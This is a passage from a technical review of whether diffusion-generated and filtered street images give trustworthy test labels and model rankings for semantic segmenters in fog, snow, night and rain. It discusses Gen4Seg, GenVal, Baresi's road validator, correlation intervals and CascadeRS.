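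Editing tools differ in which parts of an image they change unintentionally. In Yin and colleagues' comparison, DiffEdit and Blended Latent Diffusion kept the background intact but redrew the object, so changing its colour changed other features too. Plug-and-Play and MasaCtrl preserved the object but altered the background next to it. Either fault can make the mask inaccurate if it moves the border between object and background.

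### When weather hides what the mask labels

GenVal, Foggy Cityscapes and Cityscape-Adverse all reuse fair-weather masks. This assumes that weather changes how a scene looks but not the class of any pixel. Loiseau and colleagues admit that this assumption may be questionable when snow covers the ground. They argue that ACDC, whose annotators consulted clear-weather photographs, does much the same, so snow-covered pavement counts as pavement in both tests.

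That seems fair for pavements, but ACDC leaves out pixels that stayed unclear to its annotators, while GenVal scores pixels even if the added weather has made them unreadable. Loiseau and colleagues acknowledge this difference and suggest handling ambiguity in later work. The ACDC team also filmed real snow, where a ridge or a row of parked cars may still show the position of a buried kerb. A generated image contains such traces only if the generator drew them.

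A tester can calculate how much detail simulated fog removes. In the densest version of Foggy Cityscapes, only 0.25% of the light gets through over 100 metres. At that distance, a pedestrian's coat and a wall that differ by 80 brightness levels in clear air differ by only 0.2 of a level. Image files normally store whole numbers, so the pedestrian practically vanishes from the picture, but those pixels are still labelled "person" in the mask. A tester who uses the fog equation could exclude pixels below a chosen transmission. A diffusion model provides no transmission value, so the tester would have to find the unreadable pixels another way.

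ACDC offers a separate score, the average uncertainty-aware IoU, which rewards a segmenter for reporting low confidence on pixels that a person could not label from the bad-weather image alone, and high confidence on the rest. Sakaridis and colleagues also warn that masks for real images can be wrong in bad weather. BDD100K's annotators labelled bad-weather images the same way as ordinary ones, which left severe errors in the masks.

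Sometimes the condition arguably changes the class. In the flooded streets that Loiseau and colleagues generated, the inherited mask still labels the water as "road". Cityscapes has no class for water, so a segmenter scored on these images would be marked correct for labelling deep floodwater as road, even though a vehicle that acted on that label might drive into it.

### The safeguards in Gen4Seg

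Gen4Seg, the editing method by Yin and colleagues, tries to protect the mask both during and after the edit. In a diffusion model, each word of the prompt has an attention map that shows how strongly the word influences each part of the image. If the prompt turns a red bus blue, the word "blue" should act on the bus and nowhere else. At each denoising step, the program computes the edited words' share of the total attention at every position inside the bus's mask. It averages these shares to a single number s and computes the penalty

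L = (1 − s)².

The method adjusts the unfinished image until L is no more than 0.2, which means s is at least 0.55. It then replaces everything outside the mask with the same area from the parallel run that reproduces the photograph. These measures and ControlNet together reduced the average structural change from 0.052 to 0.005, where 0 means no change.

A change of weather affects the whole image, so there is no area outside the edit to restore. Yin and colleagues apply the attention penalty only when they edit single objects. For snow or night edits, which matter most to a test of driving, whether the mask still matches the image depends on ControlNet, the features copied from the original photograph, and filters applied afterwards.

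Some of these filters use CLIP, a network that converts images and texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for a picture and a description that fits it. Gen4Seg checks that the edited picture fits the new description, that it still resembles the original photograph, and that the edit changed the picture's numbers in the same direction as the description's. These checks can catch an edit that failed altogether, but each gives a single score for the whole picture, so they are unlikely to catch a pole that has moved by two pixels.

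Yin and colleagues also filter individual pixels, using UperNet, a segmenter trained on real images, as a surrogate. They compute each pixel's loss, which is the negative logarithm of the confidence UperNet gives to the class in the mask. For each class, they average this loss over all its pixels in the real photographs. If a pixel in an edited image has a loss more than twice or less than half its class average, they delete its label, which excludes the pixel from the test.

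For example, if the average loss for "person" is 0.5, the filter keeps pixels with a loss between 0.25 and 1.0, which means that UperNet gave "person" a confidence between 78% and 37%. The lower limit is odd because a good segmenter is nearly certain about most pixels, and a few bad ones raise the average, so the rule as written should delete a large share of the easy pixels. Yet in a trial with UperNet on 200 Pascal images, the filter flagged more than a tenth of the area in only 14. Perhaps the code applies the rule in a milder form.

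### Does the filter delete real failures?

The upper limit is more worrying for anyone who wants to find failures. Suppose the generator has drawn a pedestrian on a dark street exactly where the mask has one, and UperNet gives "person" a confidence of only 5%. The loss is 3.0, so the filter deletes the pedestrian from the mask. Any other segmenter that misses the same pedestrian is then not penalized. A high loss shows only that UperNet's prediction doesn't match the mask. The generator may have drawn the wrong thing, or UperNet may have failed in the dark, as the tested segmenters might too.

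The filter comes from *FreeMask*, which used it on training images and set only an upper limit. Ignoring some hard but correct pixels does little harm in training if enough others remain, but in a test it raises the score. Gen4Seg also measures the class averages on real photographs, whereas *FreeMask* used synthetic images. If night doubles the loss of every pedestrian, the average therefore stays the same, and the filter removes more pixels in the conditions that segmenters find hardest.

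Yin and colleagues knew that informative edits also cause large losses, and they say they chose the factor of 2 to avoid filtering too much. They report that the deleted regions they looked at were object borders, failed drawings and nonsensical areas. When they tried other surrogates on the same 200 Pascal images, OCRNet flagged 14, Segmenter 19 and Mask2Former 23. The remaining images had CLIP scores between 0.87 and 0.90, and they concluded that the choice of surrogate hardly matters.

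This only partly answers the objection. The CLIP score has little to do with whether the deleted pixels were really mislabelled. Mask2Former flagged over 60% more images than UperNet, but this doesn't show whether the flags came from the segmenters' own mistakes. A stronger segmenter should make fewer mistakes, but it also has a lower average loss, which lowers the limit for flagging an image. People could check more directly by looking at a sample of deleted pixels and counting how many the generator had drawn correctly. UperNet is at least not one of the 13 segmenters in the benchmark, so no benchmarked model determines which of its own errors count.

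### The control test and what the edits did to the scores

To see whether diffusion itself harms the scores, Yin and colleagues added noise to the original photographs and removed it again without changing the description. The mean mIoU of the 13 segmenters fell from 84.43 on the original Pascal images to 83.19 on the reconstructed ones. On COCO, the other photo collection, it fell from 44.58 to 43.89. Yin and colleagues use the reconstructed images, not the originals, as the baseline for measuring the effect of appearance edits. But the control contains no edit, so it can't show whether outlines move only when the program adds snow or changes a material.

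The loss from reconstruction also varied around the average. On Pascal, it was about half a point for Mask2Former and 2.6 points for X-Decoder. X-Decoder scored 87.21 on both the reconstructed Pascal images and the weather edits, so its whole apparent drop in bad weather came from the diffusion process.

| Mean mIoU of 13 segmenters | Pascal | COCO |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 84.43 | 44.58 |
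| Reconstructed, no edit | 83.19 | 43.89 |
| Object's colour changed | 80.47 | 41.92 |
| Object's material changed | 60.04 | 39.15 |
| Weather changed | 79.64 | 37.47 |
| Style changed (e.g. to a painting) | 76.15 | 35.59 |

Yin and colleagues conclude that segmenters are most vulnerable to changes of material. That fits the Pascal results, but on COCO the weather and style edits reduced performance more. The 23-point drop on Pascal may also come partly from the labels. One of the example prompts turns "a cat" into "a wooden cat sculpture", and another turns an aircraft into a wooden model. The mask still labels the sculpture "cat", and it is debatable whether a segmenter is wrong to label it as something else.

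Newer models held up better under these changes of appearance. On Pascal, the older convolutional networks kept between 81% and 86% of their score, while the models that accept class names as free text kept between 90% and 94%. When Yin and colleagues shrank or moved an object, average Pascal scores fell by 1.5 to 3.3 points, and the newer models' advantage mostly disappeared. The labels are more likely to match the images after these edits, because the program applies the same geometric formula to the object's pixels and its label, and scores only the object, not the background painted into the gap.

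People also picked the best of the final images by hand. For the appearance edits, Yin and colleagues used photographs in which the largest object fills more than a fifth of the picture, and they excluded people and animals facing the camera because the diffusion model distorted their faces. These choices make the labels more trustworthy, but they also remove most of the thin and distant objects, for which a small shift matters more, so the good result of the control test may not carry over to a crowded street.

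### A validator that compares roads

Baresi, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Domain Augmentation for Autonomous Driving Testing Using Diffusion Models*, tested lane-keeping software, which steers a simulated car using camera images. They used diffusion models to give the simulated road new surroundings, such as a forest or a dust storm. Keeping the labels correct was simpler than in segmentation because the images needed no full mask, but the road had to keep its shape, or the correct steering angle would change.

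Baresi and colleagues' validator uses a segmenter, U-Net, to mark the road in the image before and after the edit, then scores the similarity of the two results from 0 to 1. It discards edits that score below 0.9. The researchers chose this limit after comparing 150 simulator images that they had sorted by hand into straight roads, left turns and right turns. The validator rejected about 48% of the images from a model that follows written instructions. It rejected less than 1% of the images made by inpainting, which repaints only what lies outside the road, and 12% of those made by inpainting followed by a second pass over the whole image.

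They then showed people 108 pairs of images, half of which the validator had accepted, and asked whether the road had the same shape and direction in both. At least two thirds of the participants agreed on 87 pairs:

| | People saw the same road | People saw a different road |
|---|---|---|
| Validator accepted | 48 | 3 |
| Validator rejected | 16 | 20 |

The 3% false-positive rate in the paper's abstract is 3 out of all 87 pairs. A tester would more likely want to know what share of the bad pairs the validator accepted, which was 3 out of 23, or 13%. The validator also rejected 16 of the 64 good pairs, or 25%. These are small samples, and they leave out the 21 pairs on which people could not agree, which were presumably the hardest.

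The validator may reject a good image because U-Net can't segment the road in the dark. Baresi and colleagues consider this the less serious error, since it mainly wastes time. It would be more serious in a test of segmentation, because the remaining images would be those that a segmenter already handles well. The limit of 0.9 also suits wide objects better than thin ones. If the similarity were an IoU, a pole 6 pixels wide could move by only a third of a pixel before the validator discarded the image.

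The basic version checks only the road. For a trial in CARLA, Baresi and colleagues extended it to pedestrians, vehicles, traffic signs and traffic lights, though the human study had asked only about roads. In the trial, a driving system ran 25 red lights that it had not run in the unedited simulation. The check compares the position and shape of a traffic light but not its colour, so some lamps may have stopped looking red without being detected. Baresi and colleagues excluded snow and rain because a slippery road calls for different driving even if its shape is the same.

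Images that passed the validator could also be unrealistic. Of the 600 failures in the lane-keeping tests, 411 came from the instruction-following model, whose images people had rated the least realistic. Baresi and colleagues suggest that unrealistic images may have misled the software even though the road was correct. Some of those failures could therefore be false alarms.

### What people can check

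Research on testing image classifiers offers a sensible procedure for human checks. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) asks people whether a generated image is valid and whether it still has the label of the image it came from, then compares their answers on validity with those of automatic validators. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) asks several people similar questions about each image, but only about images the classifier got wrong.

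That restriction makes sense because bad labels are concentrated among the apparent failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 generated images have a seriously wrong mask, and a segmenter appears to fail on all of them. If it really fails on 5% of the other 950, that adds about 48 true failures. An engineer reviewing the failures would find a wrong mask in about half of them, even though 95% of the masks in the test set are sound.

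Hardly anyone glancing at a whole image would notice a pole two pixels out of place, so segmentation needs a stricter check. Annotators could label a sample of generated images without seeing the inherited masks, and their labels could then be compared with those masks. At the Cityscapes rate of an hour and a half per image, 50 images would take one annotator about two weeks of full-time work. The agreement should be compared with the 96% of pixels on which two annotators agreed for real Cityscapes images. It should also be computed separately for thin classes such as poles, which cover too few pixels to affect the overall figure much.

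## Whether synthetic tests rank models correctly

Label errors, such as a misplaced pole, lower the score of almost every segmenter, so a synthetic test that contains them may still rank segmenters correctly. Loiseau and colleagues checked this for GenVal, their method of generating street images from Cityscapes masks, and their experiment is still the main evidence on ranking in this field.

### The GenVal experiment

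Loiseau and colleagues gathered 40 publicly available segmenters, all trained only on Cityscapes. They ranged from the small, fast MobileNetV3 to transformers such as SegFormer and SETR. The researchers generated images of fog, rain, snow, night and India from the Cityscapes validation masks and computed each segmenter's mIoU on them. They then did the same with real photographs, using ACDC for the first four conditions and the Indian Driving Dataset for India.

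To compare the two sets of scores they used Pearson's correlation coefficient. If segmenter i has the synthetic score xᵢ and the real score yᵢ, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages, it is

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

An r of 1 means that all the points lie on one rising line, and an r of 0 means there is no linear relationship. Adding the same amount to every synthetic score leaves r unchanged.

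The table gives the correlation with real scores for each kind of test. In the first row, the test is the ordinary Cityscapes validation set, which shows fair weather and takes no extra work.

| Scores compared with real scores | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes validation photographs | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.78 |
| GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
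| GenVal with SDXL | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| TSIT, a GAN | – | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.83 | – |
| Physical fog simulator | 0.82 | – | – | – | – |

If scores follow a bell curve, a synthetic test whose correlation with real scores is r has a ½ + arcsin(r)/π chance of putting two randomly chosen segmenters in the right order. That is 82% for r = 0.85 and 63% for r = 0.39, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Even at r = 0.85, the test would put more than one pair in six in the wrong order. These figures are rough, because real scores are less smoothly distributed than a bell curve.

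Four of the segmenters ranked in the same order on generated snow images as in real snow, but in a different order on fair-weather Cityscapes. On Cityscapes, SegFormer scored 80.9 and a DeepLab network 80.8, so they were practically tied, ahead of SETR with 76.9 and MobileNet with 69.5. In real snow, SETR came first with 61.7, followed by SegFormer with 57.3, DeepLab with 45.0 and MobileNet with 36.6. On the generated snow images, their scores in the same order were 46.5, 43.9, 40.7 and 34.4.

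### When the free test does as well

Synthetic tests have a large advantage over plain Cityscapes validation scores at night and in snow, a smaller one in rain, and none in fog. For Indian streets, the default generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, did slightly worse than the Cityscapes scores. A team that already had those scores would have gained nothing by using it to generate foggy or Indian streets.

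This pattern makes sense if fog and Indian roads mostly require the same skills as a German street by day, while darkness requires different ones. It also qualifies the finding of de Jorge and colleagues, who pooled the ACDC conditions, that fair-weather scores predict scores under a shift reasonably well. Loiseau and colleagues analyzed each condition separately and found that the prediction holds in fog but largely fails at night.

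SDXL did much better than Stable Diffusion 1.5 in fog and India, and about the same elsewhere. Loiseau and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger generators will improve virtual testing further. They may be right, but SDXL's higher resolution, the tuning of its mask and prompt strengths, and the longer training of its ControlNet could each explain part of the gain. The 0.93 for India is especially odd because the images still had the street layouts of German cities.

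The GAN came within 0.04 of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in all three conditions where Loiseau and colleagues compared them. But the GAN needs real photographs for training, and a team that has them could arguably label some and test on those directly. The fog simulator beat both the default generator and the free test.

### How precise the correlations are

The 40 segmenters are a sample of the models someone might want to rank, and another 40 would have given somewhat different correlations. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is Fisher's transformation, which converts r into a number whose error is roughly normal:

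z = ½ ln((1 + r) / (1 − r)).

For n independent models, the 95% interval for z extends 1.96/√(n − 3) on either side, and converting both ends back to correlations gives the interval for r. With r = 0.85 and n = 40, z is 1.256 and the margin is 0.322, so the interval for z runs from 0.934 to 1.578 and the interval for r from 0.73 to 0.92.

| Condition | Cityscapes photographs, 95% interval | GenVal with Stable Diffusion 1.5, 95% interval |
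|---|---|---|
| Fog | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.60 to 0.87 |
| Rain | 0.41 to 0.79 | 0.75 to 0.92 |
| Snow | 0.27 to 0.73 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| Night | 0.09 to 0.63 | 0.73 to 0.92 |
| India | 0.62 to 0.88 | 0.51 to 0.84 |

The advantage looks solid at night and, by a smaller margin, in snow. In rain the intervals overlap a little, but the advantage could still be real. Both correlations use the same 40 models and the same real scores, and a test that accounted for this would be more sensitive. That test would require the individual scores, which the paper shows as dots in a plot. Loiseau and colleagues have released generated images, model checkpoints and evaluation code, so another team could recompute the scores.

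The true intervals are wider than those in the table, because the 40 segmenters aren't independent. Of the models that Loiseau and colleagues list, 23 are built on some version of ResNet and eight are SegFormers. Models from the same family tend to do well or badly together, so the eighth SegFormer adds much less information than the first. The list has about 15 families. Treating it as 15 independent models is a guess, but probably closer to the truth than 40. The interval for 0.85 would then run from 0.60 to 0.95, and the one for 0.77 from 0.43 to 0.92.

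Generating more images doesn't help with this. Loiseau and colleagues varied the number of generated images up to 2,000 per condition and found that the correlations, including the disappointing 0.71 for India, stabilized at about 500 images. That result applies to the particular set of models they compared. Separating two segmenters half a point apart may well take more than 500 images, and since Cityscapes has only 500 validation masks, a larger set has to reuse the same street layouts.

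### Class by class

The mIoU averages 19 classes, and a vehicle developer may care about only a few of them. Loiseau and colleagues also computed the correlation separately for each class:

| Class | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Sidewalk | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Building | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
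| Wall | 0.03 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| Fence | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Pole | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Traffic light | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Traffic sign | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.26 |
| Vegetation | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Terrain | 0.31 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.55 | – |
| Sky | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Person | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
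| Rider | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Car | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Truck | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| Bus | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Train | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.65 | – |
| Motorcycle | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Bicycle | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −0.16 |

Cars are the most consistent class, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.78 in the four ACDC conditions. Riders are much less reliable, at 0.27 in fog. With 40 independent models, a correlation weaker than about 0.31 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which includes those for riders in fog, poles in snow (0.29) and bicycles in India (−0.16).

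In rain, snow and at night, no single class has a correlation as high as that of the overall mIoU. In fog, the 19 class correlations average 0.46, while the overall figure is 0.77. This is probably because flaws in the generated images shift the scores for different classes in different directions, for example up for fences and down for signs. Averaging over 19 classes cancels much of this error and leaves the segmenter's general quality. The overall correlation is therefore too optimistic a guide to whether synthetic tests can identify the segmenter that is best at finding pedestrians. For persons in rain, the correlation is 0.52, which by the earlier formula means that the test puts about two in three pairs of segmenters in the right order.

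A low class correlation can have causes other than the generator. Loiseau and colleagues point out that the lowest values for India and for night are for bicycles and buses, which rarely appear in those conditions. If the real test contains few buses, two or three of them can determine which segmenter scores best, and no synthetic test could predict that reliably. The low value for sky in rain (0.07) may have a different, more harmless cause. If nearly all segmenters label the sky about equally well, there is hardly any order to predict.

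### Fixed corruptions as a rival

If test images only have to rank models, applying a simple filter to real images may be enough. Agnihotri and colleagues compared scores on their 15 filtered versions of Cityscapes with scores on ACDC. They list 26 combinations of architecture and backbone trained on Cityscapes, including Mask2Former and InternImage, which are newer than most of the GenVal models. Some combinations appear twice, with different crop sizes.

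| Score on filtered photographs | Real condition | Correlation | 95% interval for 26 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 filters | ACDC | 0.759 | 0.53 to 0.89 |
| Snow filter | Snow | 0.867 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| Frost filter | Fog | 0.680 | 0.40 to 0.84 |
| Fog filter | Fog | 0.349 | −0.04 to 0.65 |
| Brightness filter | Night | 0.270 | −0.13 to 0.60 |

In GenVal, the snow filter ranked models about as well as generated snow did, even though it puts no snow on the road. The night result is less surprising, because the standard brightness filter makes a photograph lighter and so was unlikely to be a good substitute for darkness.

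Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the snow filter effectively mimics the damage done by real snow. The frost result casts doubt on this kind of explanation, because pasting a picture of frost over a photograph predicted the ranking of segmenters in real fog better than adding artificial fog did, though the intervals overlap. A likelier explanation is that some segmenters handle almost any image damage better than others do. Each segmenter's lowest score across the 15 filters, which isn't tied to any particular weather, also predicted the ACDC scores, slightly better than the mean did. GenVal's success may have the same cause. One could test this by checking whether generated snow images predict the ranking at real night as well as generated night images do. If they did, the word "night" in the prompt would be contributing very little to the prediction.

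Loiseau and colleagues also tested the standard fog filter and report 0.70, twice the figure of Agnihotri and colleagues. The same photographs without fog gave 0.78, so the filter seems to have made the prediction slightly worse. The 0.70 probably comes from the underlying photographs, because a filtered photograph is still mostly a Cityscapes photograph, and a segmenter that is good at the original will usually be good at a mildly damaged copy.

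It is harder to say why the other figure is so much lower. The GenVal list includes many small and old networks that do badly everywhere, which widens the range of scores and raises any correlation. The list of Agnihotri and colleagues has a larger share of strong models. The two teams may also have set the filter to different strengths. Chance could contribute too, since even if there were no real difference, two independent samples of 40 and 26 models would show a gap this large about 6% of the time. Even the 0.759 is hard to interpret without knowing how well unfiltered Cityscapes scores predict ACDC scores for the 26 models.

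Agnihotri and colleagues nevertheless argue that nobody needs to photograph real bad weather, because the filters are a reliable proxy. Their own results contradict this for fog and night, none of the 15 filters imitates rain, and they tested only one severity. They also needed 4,006 real images, which had taken another team years of labour, to learn that the snow filter works and the fog filter doesn't. Nobody could have predicted this from the filters alone, so nobody could check a filter for a condition that has no real dataset.

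*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger benchmark from the same group at the University of Mannheim, repeats the claim. It covers 76 segmenters on four datasets, but it bases this claim on the same comparison with ACDC and refers to the smaller paper for details, so it is not independent support. It calls the correlations for fog and brightness weak but still counts them in favour of the filters because they are positive.

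The researchers also found only a weak correlation between the worst filtered scores of segmenters trained on Cityscapes and those of their counterparts trained on ADE20K, a general photo collection. How well a design withstands the filters evidently depends on the training data too, so a robustness ranking from one dataset may not hold for another.

### Whether the strong models stay in order

A team usually chooses among a few strong segmenters. A correlation over 40 models of mixed quality may be only weak evidence that a synthetic test ranks those few correctly.

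Loiseau and colleagues give the real night scores of seven segmenters, each the best of its architecture on Cityscapes. They fall into two clumps. Four convolutional networks score between 12 and 17, and three transformers between 31 and 40. The last column below contains invented synthetic scores, chosen to be as wrong as possible within each clump:

| Segmenter | Real night mIoU | Invented synthetic mIoU |
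|---|---|---|
| Semantic FPN | 11.8 | 25 |
| MobileNetV3 | 13.3 | 24 |
| DeepLabv3+ | 16.3 | 23 |
| PSPNet | 16.6 | 22 |
| SegFormer-B5 | 30.6 | 37 |
| SETR-PUP | 37.3 | 36 |
| Segmenter | 40.2 | 35 |

The invented test reverses the order within the transformers and within the convolutional networks, so anyone using it would pick the worst of the three strong models. Pearson's correlation is still 0.91, because the gap between the two groups is much larger than the differences within them. Spearman's rank correlation, which uses each model's position instead of its score, is only 0.50.

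For this reason, *Benchmarking Face Recognition without Real Faces* (2026) reports both coefficients for its synthetic test images and treats keeping the models in order as the minimum requirement. Both segmentation studies report Pearson correlations as their main results. Rank correlation can also be high when a test only separates old models from new ones, but it doesn't depend on how far apart the two groups score, so a wide gap can't hide models ranked in the wrong order.

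GenVal did much better than the invented test. Loiseau and colleagues describe its actual scores for the seven as rising consistently with the real ones. However, three transformers are very few, and a random ordering of them would be correct one time in six. The snow example adds a little more support. The generated images put SETR ahead of SegFormer, as real snow did, while the Cityscapes scores put SegFormer ahead.

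One can also estimate how far the correlation would fall in a narrower group. Suppose the synthetic scores of the strong models vary only u times as much as those of all 40, and the relationship between synthetic and real scores is otherwise the same. Then the correlation within the strong group is

r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

For r = 0.85 and u = ½, r′ is 0.63, which puts about 72% of pairs in the right order. With u = ⅓, r′ falls to 0.47. The real value could be higher or lower, because the scatter among transformers may differ from that among older networks. It would be easy to compute from the released GenVal models, and more useful to a developer than the figure for all 40.

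Loiseau and colleagues recommend using synthetic images to weed out weak prototypes before paying for real data. On this evidence, that is sensible for night and snow. A segmenter that falls 10 points behind on generated night images is probably worse on real ones too. The evidence gives less support for using synthetic images to choose between the top two models. Loiseau and colleagues also show generated floods and fires, where SegFormer-B5 looks better than Semantic FPN and MobileNetV3. This is consistent with SegFormer-B5 being more robust in general, but with no real flood images to compare, that conclusion is an extrapolation from five conditions that do have real images.

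### Current generators and newer models

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL date from 2022 and 2023, and the 40 segmenters are no newer. Searches up to October 2026 found no repeat of the experiment with both current image generators and segmenters built on foundation models such as DINOv2, though one may exist. Loiseau and colleagues expected better generators to improve the results without changing the main findings. That is plausible, but it is less clear whether the findings would hold for newer segmenters, because the best of them may score closer together, and the best models are already the hardest to rank.

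The closest recent studies did not test whether synthetic images rank models in the same order as real weather does. Yin and colleagues measured how far scores fell after images were edited. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used a jury of vision-language models to judge the realism of images from newer generators. For snow, the jury accepted 92.5% of the images from Flux and from Qwen, and 91.7% of real ACDC photographs. A correct ranking does not require realism, since the crude snow filter ranks segmenters well, and realistic snow may still rank them badly.

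*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether drone images made with a current generator rank models correctly. The study covered detectors, which draw boxes around objects instead of labelling every pixel. In the first case, the researchers used Nano Banana Pro to add debris to real aerial views of roads, and people drew new boxes on the results. Four vision-language systems, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, all scored lower on the 200 synthetic images than on 76 real ones, but their order stayed the same. Four models can be ranked in 24 ways, so the two orders would match by luck about 4% of the time.

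In the second case, the synthetic images ranked the models poorly. Zhi and colleagues ran four conventional detectors on 446 synthetic images from a different generator and on 1,610 real images from VisDrone, a public general-purpose drone benchmark. All four scored higher on the synthetic images, the best detector changed, and three of the six pairs switched order, which is no better than chance. The synthetic images showed more specialized scenes, such as illegal fishing and water rescue, so the reversals may come from the content rather than the generator. In a separate audit, Zhi and colleagues found that the synthetic collection also had too few small objects. They caution that the two cases differ in too many ways to determine why their results differed.

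Their method for handling uncertainty in the first case would also suit segmentation. They drew a new set of images at random from the real test, allowing repeats, scored all four systems on it, and recorded the difference in score for each pair. They repeated this 10,000 times and took the middle 95% of each pair's differences as an interval. They did the same for the synthetic images. A pair counts as preserved if both intervals lie on the same side of zero, as reversed if they lie on opposite sides, and as unresolved if either includes zero. No pair in the debris case counted as reversed. They did not apply the method to the second case, so some of its three reversals could involve systems with such similar scores that more images would change their order.

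For segmenters, a tester would store each image's TP, FP and FN counts for each class, sum them over each random draw of images and recompute the mIoU. This accounts for the chance selection of test images. It also compares the two candidates a team is choosing between, which a correlation over 40 models can't do.

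## Why a correct ranking can come with a wrong error rate

Suppose three segmenters score 20, 30 and 40 mIoU on real night images, and 50, 55 and 60 on synthetic ones. The correlation between the two sets of scores is exactly 1. Yet with a pass mark of 45, all three segmenters pass on the synthetic images and none pass on the real ones.

If the scores lie on the line

synthetic = a + b · real,

with b above zero, the correlation is 1 whatever a and b are. In the example, a is 40 and b is ½, so the synthetic test also halves the differences between models. A team that asks for a 10-point gain before it replaces a segmenter would turn down one that is 14 points better on real images, because the synthetic test shows a gain of only 7.

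### Generated snow that was too hard

Synthetic scores can also be too low, as with the four segmenters that Loiseau and colleagues ranked correctly in generated snow:

| Segmenter | Real snow | Generated snow | Real minus generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | 36.6 | 34.4 | 2.2 |
| DeepLab | 45.0 | 40.7 | 4.3 |
| SegFormer | 57.3 | 43.9 | 13.4 |
| SETR | 61.7 | 46.5 | 15.2 |

The correlation for these four models is 0.98. But with a pass mark of 50, SegFormer and SETR would pass in real snow, while none of the four would pass in generated snow. SETR scores 15 points lower in real snow than on clear Cityscapes images, and 30 points lower in generated snow.

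Adding a constant to the generated-snow scores doesn't fix this. The average difference from the real-snow scores is 8.8 points, and adding it would overrate MobileNet by 6.6 points and underrate SETR by 6.4. A straight line fits better, with each point in generated snow corresponding to about 2.1 points in real snow, but it can't hold over the whole range because it predicts a negative mIoU for any segmenter that scores below 18 in generated snow. Fitting the line also requires real snow images, and a team testing for floods wouldn't have the equivalent flood images.

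It is unclear why the strong models lose more. Label errors may be one cause, since they cap the score of a precise model but hardly affect a less precise one. GenVal's low resolution could have a similar effect if the stronger models are ahead partly because they segment small objects better. The snow may also be too thick. These four models were chosen from 40 to illustrate the method, so the other 36 may show a different pattern.

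Loiseau and colleagues conclude only that synthetic data can help assess the "relative robustness" of models, which is a fair reading of their evidence. Their chart of seven segmenters at night shows only relative scores, because it divides each model's score by that of the weakest, Semantic FPN. On real night images, Semantic FPN scores 11.8 and the best model scores 40.2, which is 3.4 times as high. A synthetic test that gave them 17.7 and 60.3 would produce the same bars, even though both scores would be 1.5 times the real ones.

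### The tester chooses the weather

A tester who uses a physical fog model chooses the visibility. If a segmenter scores 70 in clear air and 20 in dense fog, every score in between occurs at some visibility, so the tester in effect chooses the score too.

The mix of visibilities in a test also affects the error rate. A segmenter might miss 2% of pedestrians at a visibility of 600 metres, 5% at 150 metres and 30% at 50 metres. A synthetic test with equal numbers of pedestrians at each visibility would give a miss rate of 12%. If 80% of the pedestrians that a car meets in real fog appear at 600 metres' visibility, 15% at 150 and 5% at 50, the real rate is just under 4%, so the synthetic rate is about three times the real one even if every image is perfect.

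At least visibility has a unit. CascadeRS, the rain program by Tijink and colleagues, has an intensity setting that runs from 10 to 100 and controls the streaks, fog, reflections and puddles together. For the fog, the program computes the share of light that reaches the camera as

t = exp(−β · D^1.7 · τ), where τ = (0.9 − 2.3L + 2.3L²) · (ρ/100)^1.2.

Here ρ is the intensity and β a density between 4.7 and 6.7. D is the estimated depth on a relative scale, and L is the share of bright pixels in the photograph, capped at 0.5. At an intensity of 50, with β = 5.7 and D = 0.5, 50% of the light gets through in a photograph with no bright pixels, and 78% in one where half the pixels are bright. The same intensity therefore produces different fog in different photographs, and because D is not in metres, one can't convert intensity to visibility. When Tijink and colleagues replaced the depth network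 with another, the fog at high intensities became even thicker.

### CascadeRS against real rain

Tijink and colleagues added rain at ten intensities to the Cityscapes validation images and ran three pretrained segmenters on them: SegFormer and two networks built for speed, FastSeg and GCNet. They computed the mIoU of each image and compared the distribution of scores with those for real rain images from ACDC and for the original clear photographs.

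SegFormer's scores on CascadeRS overlapped substantially with its scores in real rain. As the intensity rose, its mIoU fell gradually from above the real-rain reference to below it. FastSeg and GCNet lost accuracy much faster, so no single intensity is likely to match real rain for all three models.

The choice of rain intensity may even decide the ranking. In another experiment, Tijink and colleagues trained GCNet and a version of SegFormer on clear Cityscapes images only. GCNet scored higher than SegFormer on clear images (71.6 to 68.1) but lower in real rain (35.5 to 42.6). If their scores cross as the rain gets heavier, GCNet will rank first in a test with light rain and second in a test with heavy rain.

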